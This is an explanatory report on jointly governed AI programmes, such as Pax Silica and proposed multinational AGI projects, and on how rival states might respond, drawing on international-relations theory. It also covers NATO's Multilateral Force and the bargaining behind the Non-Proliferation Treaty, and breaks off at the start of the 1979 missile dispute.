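# How rivals respond to jointly governed AI programmes, and how AI capability can be verified

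## What is a jointly governed AI programme?

A jointly governed AI programme is an effort by two or more states to develop, host or control advanced artificial intelligence (AI) under shared decision rules. A rival is a state outside the programme that expects to lose power or security if the programme succeeds. Joint arrangements differ in what the partners share. Some governments only coordinate the supply of chips and minerals. Researchers have proposed that governments go further by pooling computing facilities, building models together, or dividing control over a finished model so that no government can use it alone. As of mid-November 2026, these more ambitious programmes exist only as proposals.

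### Frontier AI, training compute and verification

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A developer trains such a model by using very large amounts of data to adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's output improves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model, so disputes about control are often about who holds the weights.

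Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-2 at about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and that of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. Governments have written rules around such figures because they often discover what a model can do only after a developer has trained or even released it, whereas a developer can declare a planned training run in advance. Regulators therefore check compute as an observable proxy for capability. In 2024 the usual threshold for extra scrutiny was 10²⁶ FLOP, and regulators meant it to rise over time. The proxy is useful only to the extent that compute tracks capability. Belfield, whose proposed institutions are modelled on nuclear ones, concedes that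 better algorithms, or advances in training across many sites, would weaken the case for them.

Monitoring means collecting evidence about what a state is doing, while verification means judging from that and other evidence whether the state is keeping an agreement. Suppose a government promises not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP. Inspectors who count the chips in its data centres and read the electricity meters are monitoring. If another government weighs their figures together with its own intelligence and concludes that the promise is being kept, it has verified the promise. Two governments can accept the same meter readings and still disagree about whether the promise is being kept.

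### Shared supply chains

Pax Silica is a US-led initiative to secure the minerals, chips, energy and factories on which AI depends. Seven countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington think tank ITIF, lists 25 signatories by August 2026. By then, 35 countries, perhaps including some of those signatories, had signed a separate statement on access to AI.

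Pax Silica's founding declaration, printed in full in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, encourages partnership in many fields, including "frontier foundation models". (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others adapt to particular uses.) But the declaration contains no plan to train one, no common budget and no voting rule. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, describes it as a non-binding declaration of intent that gives a political frame to export controls and bilateral deals already under way. Each government therefore still decides for itself, though Washington sets most of the terms. Pax Silica doesn't strictly meet the definition of a jointly governed AI programme, but this report includes it because it is the closest thing to one that a large group of states has signed.

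On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, signed the San Francisco Declaration. They agreed to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology and to protect the ports, power grids and networks that the supply chain needs, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). ("SI" is short for super intelligence, the US government's current name for AI.) They also agreed to set up working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains and security. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission expected to sign a week later, News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports.

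China is outside the initiative and has criticised such groupings, although the State Department said at the launch that the initiative was not meant to isolate any one country. Among other countries, the Elcano Royal Institute distinguishes allies, which help build the supply chain, from clients, which may buy chips and models but on American conditions and with lower priority in a crisis. India was not among the first members, for reasons the same analysis explains, but has now signed the San Francisco text.

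A rival can see most of Pax Silica. Its declarations and signatories are public, and a Chinese firm soon notices when a supplier stops selling to it. But a rival cannot learn from Pax Silica how capable any partner's models are, because the partners do not train models together.

### Shared computing facilities

The case for pooling computers is that a group of states can split the cost of training a model, which is the same however many people later use it. The cost of running the model grows with the number of users, and each country can pay for its own use. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) bases its proposal on this difference. The proposal is addressed to what the paper calls AI bridge powers, countries that have researchers, data and some computing but lack the scale to stay at the frontier alone. Brookings' *Middle power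 AI agency* (2026) likewise argues that no middle power can match the United States or China individually.

According to the *Blueprint*, the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. Its chart for October 2025, which uses Epoch AI's data on computing clusters, shows the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in the United States and 79,000 in the other six members of the G7 combined. The *Blueprint* projects that the leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025, and that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion, up from about $0.5 billion. It warns that these projections rest on weak data.

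They compare this with what Europe had or planned by November 2025. Jupiter, a public supercomputer in Germany with 24,000 graphics processors, was running. France was due to add Alice Recoque in 2026, and the EU planned five "gigafactories" by 2027, each with more than 100,000 specialised chips. Some training could run across sites in several countries, though the authors accept that concentrated computing still performs better. They therefore want a few core facilities, fewer than there are member states.

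The plans for the partnership leave largely open who would make decisions. Member states would oversee it and appointed managers would run it from day to day, but the founders would have to choose the voting rule. Members could contribute money, chips, data or staff, and their rights to the resulting models could grow with their contributions, as at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

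The United States and China would both be outside the partnership. It would depend, at least at first, on American chips, so Washington could estimate its capacity fairly well from sales alone. Beijing would have to rely on public information, which is plentiful for European supercomputers and includes their names, sites, opening dates and chip counts. Neither government could tell from a chip count what the partners were training. The authors expect members to share research findings among themselves and to protect the important techniques as trade secrets.

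### Shared model development

Partners in a joint project to train models would need to share machines and agree on what to train, when to start and who may use the result. Belfield proposes one such project, a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership". The US government, allies such as the UK, Japan, South Korea and some EU states, and companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI would pay for a very large computing cluster and train frontier models on it. He estimated in 2024 that a 10²⁹ FLOP training run might be possible by 2030, with a 5-gigawatt data centre and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. The project would begin with a pilot and expand only if that went well. Later, chip makers might sell their best chips to the project first, or even exclusively, to give private developers a reason to join.

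Belfield's model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share costs and receive work and aircraft according to their contribution while the United States keeps the lead. He thinks decisions by vote or consensus are unlikely, since the United States would fear being outvoted or deadlocked. He expects the US government to decide after notifying and consulting the others, whose main protection would be the freedom to object or leave. That freedom would give them some protection, because the project would need Dutch chip-making machines and Taiwanese factories, but much less than a vote would. Partners may get little in return for what they contribute. In the wartime Manhattan Project, Britain and Canada handed over research and scientists but had no part in the decisions, and after the war the United States denied them access to the bomb.

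China would not take part. Belfield calls a joint US-Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable, mainly because of espionage, and leaves relations with adversaries to later agreements.

Belfield nevertheless argues that a rival could see more of an allied project than of a purely American one. Partners would have to tell each other when a training run was due, how long it would last, how much compute it needed and which data it used. They could pass some of that on to outsiders, along with redacted risk assessments and test results, and the project might eventually admit inspectors. The argument is plausible, but it depends on how much the United States tells its allies. If they are only consulted, and the cluster is in the United States under American guard, as Belfield proposes, they may have less to pass on than he hopes. A rival might also learn things that nobody meant to share,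 because more partners mean more people with access. Belfield cites Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with British citizenship who spied on the Manhattan Project for the Soviet Union.

### Shared control over the finished model

A joint decision is an outcome that partners reach under an agreed procedure, such as a vote. A partner that loses the vote has taken part in the decision but has not controlled it. Joint control with a veto is stronger because partners cannot train or run the model unless a given partner, or a large enough group of partners, consents. A veto can be legal, like the rule of unanimity in many international bodies, or technical. Belfield describes a technical form called multiparty control, in which the chips for a training run start working only after every party has approved the job with a cryptographic key. A government that might ignore a treaty in an emergency would find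 it harder to bypass this technical veto, though engineers have yet to build the feature into leading chips at an acceptable cost.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project governed by both votes and technical vetoes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can, at any level of expertise. The proposed structure is based on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The project's nine founders would be the "Five Eyes" intelligence partners (the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries that matter to chipmaking (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). They would hire one or more companies to build the AGI and ban the training of frontier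 AI outside the project.

Votes are allocated by equity. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the eight other founders 15 per cent between them, with 10 per cent reserved for countries in good standing and 23 per cent for sale to later members. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

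That second condition matters because companies may buy some of the 23 per cent, and their shares carry no vote. If companies bought all of it and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of 77, or 67.5 per cent, and pass the two-thirds mark by itself. The founders' separate agreement would then be the only check on the United States in the voting rules, but the draft treaty in the appendix leaves that condition out.

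The technical safeguards do not depend on how anyone counts votes. Half of the project's computing would be in the United States and half in other founding states, and the leaders of every founder would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, so that unlocking the model would require two-thirds of the founders and any four could block it. Forethought intends the kill switches and the encryption to guard against an American seizure of the project after it succeeds. However, a foreign kill switch may not survive long in a data centre on American soil.

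China and Taiwan could join as ordinary members but not as founders. A state that stayed out could still be in good standing if it had not attacked a member and had verifiably not trained a model above 10²⁷ FLOP (about fifty times the compute of GPT-4) without permission. It would then receive a share of the profits, paid access to some models over the internet, and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Non-members not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade with the project. An outsider could test the models on offer and read the treaty. The draft would give it no right to inspect the data centres or see the unreleased models, even though its own training would have to be verified for it to be in good standing.

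A project that every major power joined would have no rivals in this sense. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a global project of this kind in 2023, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC).

### What exists in November 2026

Pax Silica exists as a set of signed texts and the deals around them. Europe has public supercomputers that a joint programme could use. The bridge-power partnership, the US-led allied partnership, the AGI coalition and MAGIC are proposals. Forethought describes its proposal as work in progress, and the author does not currently plan to pursue that line of research.

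In September 2026, 22 leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, called on UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards for frontier AI and enable verification. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement creates no agency and that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. In October, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build secure AI as well as govern it, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026).

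News coverage up to mid-November 2026 has yielded no example of states jointly training a frontier model, though a secret project could have escaped notice. This fits the assessment of Abecassis and colleagues, who looked for a direct precedent for multinational frontier development a year earlier, found none, and had to use CERN instead.

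## Why would a rival respond, and what are its options?

A rival usually knows that a jointly governed AI programme exists long before it can tell what the programme's models will be able to do. It may respond because it fears that the partners will attack or coerce it. Even if it is sure they plan no attack, it may respond because they could drive harder bargains once stronger. Scholars of international relations trace the fear of attack to the security dilemma and the fear of harder bargains to the commitment problem. They developed both ideas to explain armies, fleets and nuclear weapons, so applying them to AI takes some inference.

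### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives the example of the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet large enough to protect its shipping, but a fleet that size could also cut off German trade and isolate German colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet, the British objected that it could only be meant for use against them. Jervis thinks they were half right, but that they often overlooked how their own navy looked to Germany. Goodwill doesn't remove the problem, because leaders cannot bind their successors and a friendly government may be replaced by a hostile one.

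Allies can overlook the same thing. In the 1949 Senate hearings on the treaty that founded NATO, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that only an aggressor had cause to fear it, and he applied a biblical proverb to anyone who felt threatened: "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." By that reasoning, a Soviet objection to the treaty was evidence of Soviet guilt. American officials who believe that Pax Silica isolates nobody could easily read Chinese objections the same way.

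A combination of states is especially alarming. Jervis considers the dilemma insoluble when each state fears that many others will join in attacking it, since hardly any state can arm against all its neighbours at once. Winston Churchill, as First Lord of the Admiralty, worried even about the warships of small countries. He wrote that "it is sport to them" but "death to us", because purchase, diplomacy or duress might one day turn those ships against Britain.

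Jervis argues that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Europe before 1914 was close to this situation, at least as its leaders saw it. If defence has the advantage, a state can restore its safety by adding fewer arms than its neighbour did, so an arms race tends to settle down. If defensive weapons also look different from offensive ones, as a fixed fort does from a column of tanks, a state can protect itself without alarming anyone.

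Outsiders cannot easily tell whether frontier AI is meant for attack or defence. A model that finds flaws in software can help a government repair its own systems or break into someone else's, and the data centre looks the same either way. Whether AI will favour attack or defence overall is still unsettled. If it favours defence, a rival could tolerate quite a large programme.

Some rivals want more than safety. British leaders in the 1930s, who partly blamed misunderstanding for the First World War, treated Hitler as if his grievances were limited. Jervis thinks their policy helped to destroy Europe. Reassurance works on a state that is acting out of fear but may encourage an ambitious one, and outsiders can find it hard to tell which they are dealing with.

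### The commitment problem

The security dilemma explains arms races better than it explains war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, points out that war is costly for both sides, so there should be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. Suppose two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. If they are indifferent to risk, fighting is worth $30 to each, so any split that gives each more than $30 leaves both better off. A theory of war has to explain why they fail to agree on such a split.

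One reason is that states have private knowledge of their own strength and an incentive to mislead others about it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought his side's chances were about even. Japan could not correct the Russians, because they would have discounted a boast, and a convincing account of how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. This was an early case of the transparency-security trade-off, in which the access that proves a claim also reveals secrets.

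The other main reason is a commitment problem, meaning that a state cannot make a binding promise not to exploit power it will hold later. A rising state may promise future moderation to avoid being attacked while it is still weak. Once it is strong, no court or police force can hold it to that promise, and it will do better by demanding more. Its declining rival foresees this and may attack at once. In Fearon's account, the rival fights because it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept, even if it expects no invasion and doesn't doubt the other state's motives.

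His formal version gives the condition for an attack. Let *p*₁ be the rising state's chance of winning a war now and *p*₂ its higher chance later. Let *c* be the declining state's cost of war, and let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that both states give to the next period compared with the present one. The declining state attacks if

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)².

For patient states, δ is close to 1 and the right-hand side is nearly zero, because the losses from one war are small compared with those from an endless series of bad settlements. So even a modest expected decline can be enough. But the model assumes that whoever wins the war gets its way in every later period, and that rarely happens in real wars.

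In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power are the common mechanism behind several kinds of conflict. He shows that bargaining is bound to fail when the shift from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides would save by not fighting. Gradual change is safer. In a model where states bargain over land that adds to military strength, they never fight as long as each small concession changes the odds of winning only slightly, but they may fight if the next strip of land contains a mountain pass that would change the odds sharply. By analogy, a joint programme whose models improved a little every month would be less dangerous than one expected to produce a sudden, decisive lead.

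The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. It concludes that commitment problems in particular contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state develops superintelligence. Fearon's own reading of 1914 is more cautious. German leaders feared Russia's growing power, and Russia could not credibly promise restraint in the Balkans. Fearon doubts that this alone caused the war, but he thinks it made German leaders much more willing to risk one.

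### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and are not estimates for real states. A rival and a joint programme dispute something worth 100 a year for eleven years, or 1,100 in total, such as the income from a new industry. The programme will succeed at the end of this year. A preventive conflict now would give the rival half of the total, 550, at a cost of 100. If the rival waits, it can get at most the full 100 this year. From next year, the programme will be strong enough to leave it only 20 a year, just enough to keep it from fighting.

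| The rival's choice | This year | Each of the ten later years | Cost of conflict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict now | 50 | 50 | 100 | 450 |
| Waiting | 100 | 20 | 0 | 300 |
| Waiting, with a binding promise | 100 | 35 | 0 | 450 |

The rival prefers conflict to waiting by 450 to 300. A binding promise of at least 35 in each later year would remove that preference, and the programme would still do better than by fighting. If the programme also lost 100 in a conflict, it would be left with 450, compared with 650 if it gave the rival 35 a year. But the promise is hard to make binding. Next year the rival will have to accept 20, so keeping the promise would mean giving up 150 over the decade for nothing in return.

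The rival's choice depends heavily on the cost of conflict. If that cost were 300 instead of 100, conflict would be worth only 250 to the rival, which would rather wait, since waiting is worth 300. The preference changes at a cost of 250. War between nuclear-armed states would surely cost more than that on any sensible scale, which is a good reason to expect such rivals to look for a less destructive option. High costs are only partly reassuring, though, because a rival that fears conflict is also easier to pressure later. If the programme used that fear to cut its later offer from 20 to nothing, waiting would be worth 100, and the rival would prefer conflict now at any cost below 450.

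### When the rival cannot see the investment

In Fearon's model one state simply grows stronger, as a country does when its economy outpaces its neighbours', whereas partners choose whether to start a joint AI programme. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which states also choose. In their model, if an adversary can see the decision to invest, it can threaten to attack before the investment pays off. The investing state expects this and holds back, so there is no war. If the adversary can't see the decision, the investing state may be tempted to arm secretly and reveal the result when it is too late to prevent. Knowing this, the adversary may attack without conclusive evidence that the other state is arming.

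Debs and Monteiro link the argument to the causes of the Iraq War. The United States invaded in 2003 to remove weapons of mass destruction, but its inspectors later found no stockpiles.

The theory gives less support to openness than it may appear to. Monteiro's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* argues that peace always prevails when the decision to invest is perfectly transparent, because the threat of attack stops the investment. This does not support partners' hope that openness will let them build in peace. The threat also has to be believable. If war would do the rival too much harm, openness lets it watch the programme but not stop it.

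AI also doesn't fit neatly into the distinction between visible and hidden investments, because a rival could count the partners' chips without knowing whether they were training a weapon or an office assistant. It would know about the investment but have to guess how much power would shift. Debs and Monteiro's reasoning suggests that guessing is dangerous, since a rival that fears a hidden breakthrough may act on weak evidence. It may also underestimate the programme and do nothing.

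### What the rival can do

Waiting has no downside at first and keeps every other option open for a while. It suits a state that can survive a mistake. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could ignore minor upheavals on the Continent because it was an island with a stable government, while Austria, surrounded by strong powers, could not. American officials later disagreed on similar grounds over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Its opponents thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union took a lead, while its supporters thought a Soviet lead would be catastrophic. A rival with nuclear forces that could survive a first strike might reasonably wait to see what a joint AI programme produced, unless it came to believe that AI could find or disable those forces. Waiting also appeals to a rival that expects the partners to quarrel or thinks it can copy their results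 cheaply.

A vulnerable state may prefer to join the programme. Jervis observes that the easier a state is to destroy, the more reason it has to become part of a larger and more secure unit. Joining means giving up some sovereignty, which he thinks states do more readily when the other members have a compatible ideology or a common culture. A small neutral country might therefore find joining worthwhile even if China, which Forethought would admit only as an ordinary member, would not. The partners may still refuse a state that wants to join, because a new member can learn their secrets and leave.

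Bargaining requires concessions, and usually some disclosure. It works best when the parties can divide a deal into small steps, so that nobody gains much from cheating on any one of them. Inspection helps by giving warning of cheating, but even perfect inspection cannot show what a government will want in ten years. Where promises are weak, the stronger side can hand over something that it cannot easily take back. Fearon interprets the old European custom of "compensation" this way. A state that gained territory allowed others to gain as well, which gave them less reason to attack it. An AI programme might transfer chips or model weights to the rival, or agree to train smaller models, but these concessions could make the rival strong enough to threaten the partners. Finland faced a similar risk in 1939, when Stalin demanded a few tiny islands. It refused, largely because it expected him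 to use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war.

A counter-build-up appeals largely because it requires no trust in the other side. The rival pays for chips, power stations and engineers, or finds allies to share the expense. In Jervis's view, the main drawback of arming quickly is that a state gives up cooperation and increases the danger of arms races and war. The option suits a state that can keep pace. In the worked example, a build-up that raised the rival's later share from 20 to 50 a year would be better than conflict if it cost less than 150 in all. A rival that expects to keep paying for ever may conclude otherwise. Powell describes a separate route to war, in which deterring an opponent permanently costs more than trying to remove the threat once.

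Propaganda costs much less than a build-up, but governments discount what adversaries tell them. In July 1914, Russian warnings made little impression in Berlin because the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Propaganda may do better with citizens and hesitant partners, who have doubts of their own, and some of its claims may be true. Jervis notes that fear holds coalitions together more readily than hope of gain, and that three coalitions dissolved before Napoleon was defeated. Propaganda therefore works best when the partners disagree about the programme and are not very afraid of the rival. Threatening language can undermine it by frightening the partners.

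Preventive sabotage exposes a rival to greater losses than propaganda but smaller losses than war. In the worked example, a rival that would otherwise wait gains 80 for each year the programme is delayed, because it receives 100 that year instead of 20. Sabotage that causes a year's delay is worth trying if the rival would lose less than 80 through lost agents, lost trade and retaliation. It is most attractive when the programme is close to success and depends on equipment the partners cannot quickly replace, and when they would struggle to prove who was responsible. The gain is temporary because the partners can rebuild and may guard the next site better. An attack would also give them the common fear that holds coalitions together. Some writers on AI hope that the threat of sabotage alone would deter dangerous programmes, an idea known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

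A rival government can combine these options. It can negotiate while building its own AI, and appeal to the public in partner countries while its spies map the data centres. Some combinations work against each other. A rival caught preparing sabotage, for example, will find it harder to convince anyone that it is negotiating in good faith.

### Does joint governance change the calculation?

In the worked example, the promise of 35 a year fails because nobody can hold the programme to it. A single partner with a veto might be able to do so, if the founding agreement granted the rival 35 a year and any change needed every partner's consent. This differs from Fearon's model, in which the rising state has no such partner inside it.

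The partner would need a reason to refuse a cut in the payment. Cutting it from 35 to 20 would free 150 for the programme, and partners who expected a share might gladly agree. A veto reassures a rival most when the partner holding it would also suffer if the rival were treated harshly, perhaps because the two trade heavily or the partner is within range of the rival's missiles. Jervis offers some historical support, finding that coalitions of rough equals usually defend the existing order because conquest brings uncertain gains and quarrels over dividing them.

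Partners in the proposed AI programmes would have unequal power. Forethought's proposal would at least give the other founders a say in major decisions, but under Belfield's, allies would only be consulted, which would do little to reassure a rival.

If the founding agreement promised the rival nothing, a veto would also let any partner stop the others from offering something later, or demand something in return for its consent. Charles de Gaulle got his way in the Common Market, the forerunner of the European Union, by threatening to break it up. A restraint that outsiders are meant to rely on should therefore be in the agreement from the start.

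Shared decisions take time, and the delay can make waiting more attractive to the rival for a while. Suppose that arguments between the partners postpone success by two years. The rival would then get 100 in each of the first three years of waiting and 20 in each of the other eight, for a total of 460, slightly more than the 450 from conflict today. But just before the programme succeeds, with nine years left, conflict is again the better option for the rival, worth 350 against 260 for waiting. The delay is useful only if the partners and the rival spend it on an agreement, or if the rival catches up in the meantime.

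Pooling resources, by contrast, can make the expected shift in power larger and faster. How much larger depends on which countries pool which resources. On the *Blueprint*'s figures, the rest of the G7 would add only about 7 per cent to America's computing power, which would hardly alter a rival's estimate. Dutch chip-making machines and Taiwanese factories matter more, because a programme that reserved their output for its members would both strengthen itself and weaken the rival. A partnership of middle powers without the United States would threaten China much less, and would probably justify a much smaller response.

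Each additional partner gives a rival another parliament, press and public to target with propaganda. If decisions must be unanimous, the rival can block one by winning over a single government, whereas under Forethought's rule it would need four of the nine founders. The veto that makes the programme's restraint believable therefore also gives outsiders a way to obstruct the programme. Persuasion may still be less bad for the partners than the alternatives, because a rival that hopes to stop the programme this way has less reason to sabotage it. If persuasion fails, the rival is left with the more drastic options and less time to use them.

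## How did the Soviet Union respond to NATO's shared nuclear programmes?

NATO twice tried to give its European members a larger role in American nuclear weapons, and both attempts alarmed the Soviet Union. In the early 1960s the United States proposed the Multilateral Force (MLF), a nuclear-armed fleet that several countries would own and crew together. In December 1979 the allies agreed to station new American missiles in western Europe and offered Moscow talks about limiting such weapons. The MLF was closer to a jointly governed programme, because in 1979 the allies shared the decision, the danger and some of the cost, but the missiles and warheads remained American.

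### The Multilateral Force

By 1960 the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe. Only the American president could release them, after which NATO's supreme commander, who is always an American, would control their use. West Germany wanted more of a say, and officials in Washington and Moscow worried that it might otherwise build its own bomb. *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (Alberque, 2017) presents the Multilateral Force (MLF) as an attempt to give the West Germans a voice in nuclear decisions while preventing them from building a bomb.

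President John F. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, set out the idea of a shared NATO nuclear force in December 1962. It might include bombers, submarines and short-range weapons. Any NATO member could take part, crews would mix nationalities, and NATO's supreme commander would be in charge. Two months later Kennedy switched to surface ships, which surprised the British, who had wanted bombers and submarines. All the members would have to agree before firing, so the United States would keep a veto.

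Soviet leaders doubted that the veto would last. In April 1963 Anatoly Dobrynin, their ambassador in Washington, predicted that West Germany would first try to replace unanimity with majority voting. This was a commitment problem, since nobody outside the alliance could stop its members from changing the rule.

Moscow objected to a shared NATO nuclear force, though some of Kennedy's advisers had guessed that it wouldn't, since the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, could create a similar one. The Soviet Union did not want to give its allies a say over nuclear weapons, and the allies showed no interest in having one. Władysław Gomułka, the Polish leader, wrote that such forces would bring the pact no advantages.

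In private, Soviet aims were limited. In October 1963 Nikita Khrushchev told the other Warsaw Pact governments that he would not oppose NATO's nuclear sharing as long as a non-proliferation treaty constrained West Germany. Poland's leader, Władysław Gomułka, was furious and wanted the treaty to ban multilateral forces by name. East Germany asked Moscow to at least keep opposing the MLF in public, for propaganda. A few weeks later the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, warned Kennedy of "dire consequences" if West Germany gained access to nuclear weapons, but he also said that Moscow would sign a treaty if Washington dropped the MLF. Alberque thinks that the Polish and East German pressure had some effect. A rival that leads its own coalition also has to satisfy its partners, who may want a harder line than it does.

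Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964, partly because he had agreed to a treaty with the Americans, and the Soviet campaign against the MLF intensified. The state news agency condemned the MLF in November. On 5 December Gromyko told the US secretary of state, Dean Rusk, that Moscow would treat the creation of an MLF "in whatever form" as a hostile act. The Warsaw Pact issued a similar statement in January, and the new premier, Alexei Kosygin, wrote to President Lyndon Johnson in February.

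### The allies' own doubts

Within two weeks of Gromyko's warning, Johnson told American officials to stop pressing the allies to agree on the MLF. He leaked his classified instructions to a newspaper so that Moscow would learn of them. The project was already in trouble inside NATO, so this was not clearly a Soviet success.

France opposed it because it would strengthen American leadership of the alliance and draw West Germany away from France. Britain disliked the prospect of West German access to nuclear weapons in peacetime. The West German chancellor, Ludwig Erhard, made matters worse by saying publicly that West Germany and the United States would share weapons between themselves if NATO could not agree. A working group of eight allies had met since October 1963 without settling the legal and technical questions, and Belgium and Turkey eventually left it.

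In December 1964 Britain proposed a substitute, the Atlantic Nuclear Force. It would have combined most of Britain's nuclear bombers, its missile submarines, at least as many American submarines, any forces France chose to add, and a fleet with mixed crews for the allies without nuclear weapons. Johnson concluded that no plan would be acceptable to both Britain and West Germany. The Bavarian politician Franz Josef Strauss said the British proposal had ended the plan it was meant to replace, though neither fleet existed.

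The allies' disagreements would probably have ended the MLF without any Soviet campaign. Soviet pressure may still have helped, because it was aimed at West German access to nuclear weapons, which worried Britain too. It also gave Johnson, who resented the time he was spending on the MLF, one more reason to drop it.

From 1965 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, promoted an alternative that officials called "software", in which allied governments would help to plan nuclear strategy but would own no weapons. Moscow protested against this as well, saying that it would give West Germany some control over nuclear weapons. American officials could not tell whether the objection was sincere or meant to divide the allies. The Soviet government had publicly denounced every version of nuclear sharing, so the Americans had to find out privately which versions it would tolerate.

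### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1965, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged drafts of what became the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). The American draft of August banned transfers of nuclear weapons to the "national control" of states without them, which left room for a joint force subject to an American veto, such as the proposed Multilateral Force (MLF). The Soviet draft of September denied those states any right "to participate in the ownership, control or use of nuclear weapons". Spurgeon Keeny, who worked for the US National Security Council, thought this wording would outlaw even NATO's existing arrangements, but he also thought Moscow might drop it if Washington gave up the MLF.

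| Arrangement | American draft, August 1965 | Soviet proposals, autumn 1965 | Text agreed in late 1966 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint force that owns its warheads | Allowed, if the US keeps its veto | Banned | Banned |
| Allied planning and consultation | Allowed | Wording broad enough to ban it | Not covered |
| American warheads on allied soil | Allowed | Wording broad enough to ban them | Not covered |

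Both sides needed another year to make the trade. Moscow followed NATO's discussions through newspapers and leaks, and Rusk joked that the openness of American society met 97 per cent of Soviet needs for information, with indiscreet officials and spies supplying the rest. This openness did little to reassure Moscow, because a rival that can follow a debate among partners also learns what the most ambitious partner wants. In a letter to Johnson in January 1966, Kosygin cited press reports about the joint force and quoted West German leaders who opposed any treaty that would block it.

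In September 1966 Erhard accepted that nobody expected a joint force any longer, and Rusk and Gromyko agreed to draft the main articles together. The next day the Soviet delegation at the United Nations accused the United States of leaving loopholes for West Germany. After Rusk complained sharply, Gromyko made an important concession by agreeing that the treaty would list only what it prohibited, and would cover warheads but not the aircraft and missiles that carry them. The negotiators worked through the text in about a week. George Bunn, an American negotiator, wrote that his side had removed the Soviet wording that threatened NATO's consultations, while the Soviets had won a ban on transfers through a group of states.

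Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars states with nuclear weapons from transferring them, or control over them, to any recipient. Article II bars states without nuclear weapons from receiving them. In April 1967 the United States gave Moscow a written list of its interpretations, under which the treaty did not cover allied planning or American weapons stationed abroad, and would no longer apply once there was a decision to go to war. The Soviet delegation accepted the list without comment and never challenged it during the negotiations. The treaty came into force in 1970.

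Through bargaining, Moscow got what Khrushchev had wanted in 1963, a legal barrier to West Germany acquiring nuclear weapons. In return it gave up the hope of using the treaty to weaken NATO. Washington gave up little in weapons, since it had already decided not to build the fleet, but the agreement strained its relations with Bonn. According to a file published by the National Security Archive, an American official drafting a reply in early 1967 to complaints from the new chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, wrote that Washington had become a victim of its own record of firm support for German interests.

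The two governments also wanted much the same thing. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance, and an independent West German bomb would have been such a challenge. A rival shouldn't expect as good a bargain if the leading partner doesn't itself want to restrain the others.

The two sides now disagree about what they settled. PIR Center (2025), a Russian research institute, writes that they set their disagreements aside to conclude the treaty. Alberque, who headed an arms control section at NATO when he wrote, argues that they had resolved those disagreements. Russia first accused NATO of violating the treaty at an NPT meeting in 2014. Moscow's silence in 1967 therefore let the allies continue nuclear sharing for decades without a formal challenge, but it did not bind later Russian governments.

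### The SS-20 and the decision of December 1979

West German leaders remembered the MLF when the next dispute began. In March 1979 Chancellor Helmut Schmidt said that his country did not want to lead on nuclear weapons, "especially not after our experience with the MLF" (quoted in *The zero option and NATO's dual-track decision*). Yet Schmidt had done much to put the subject on NATO's agenda.

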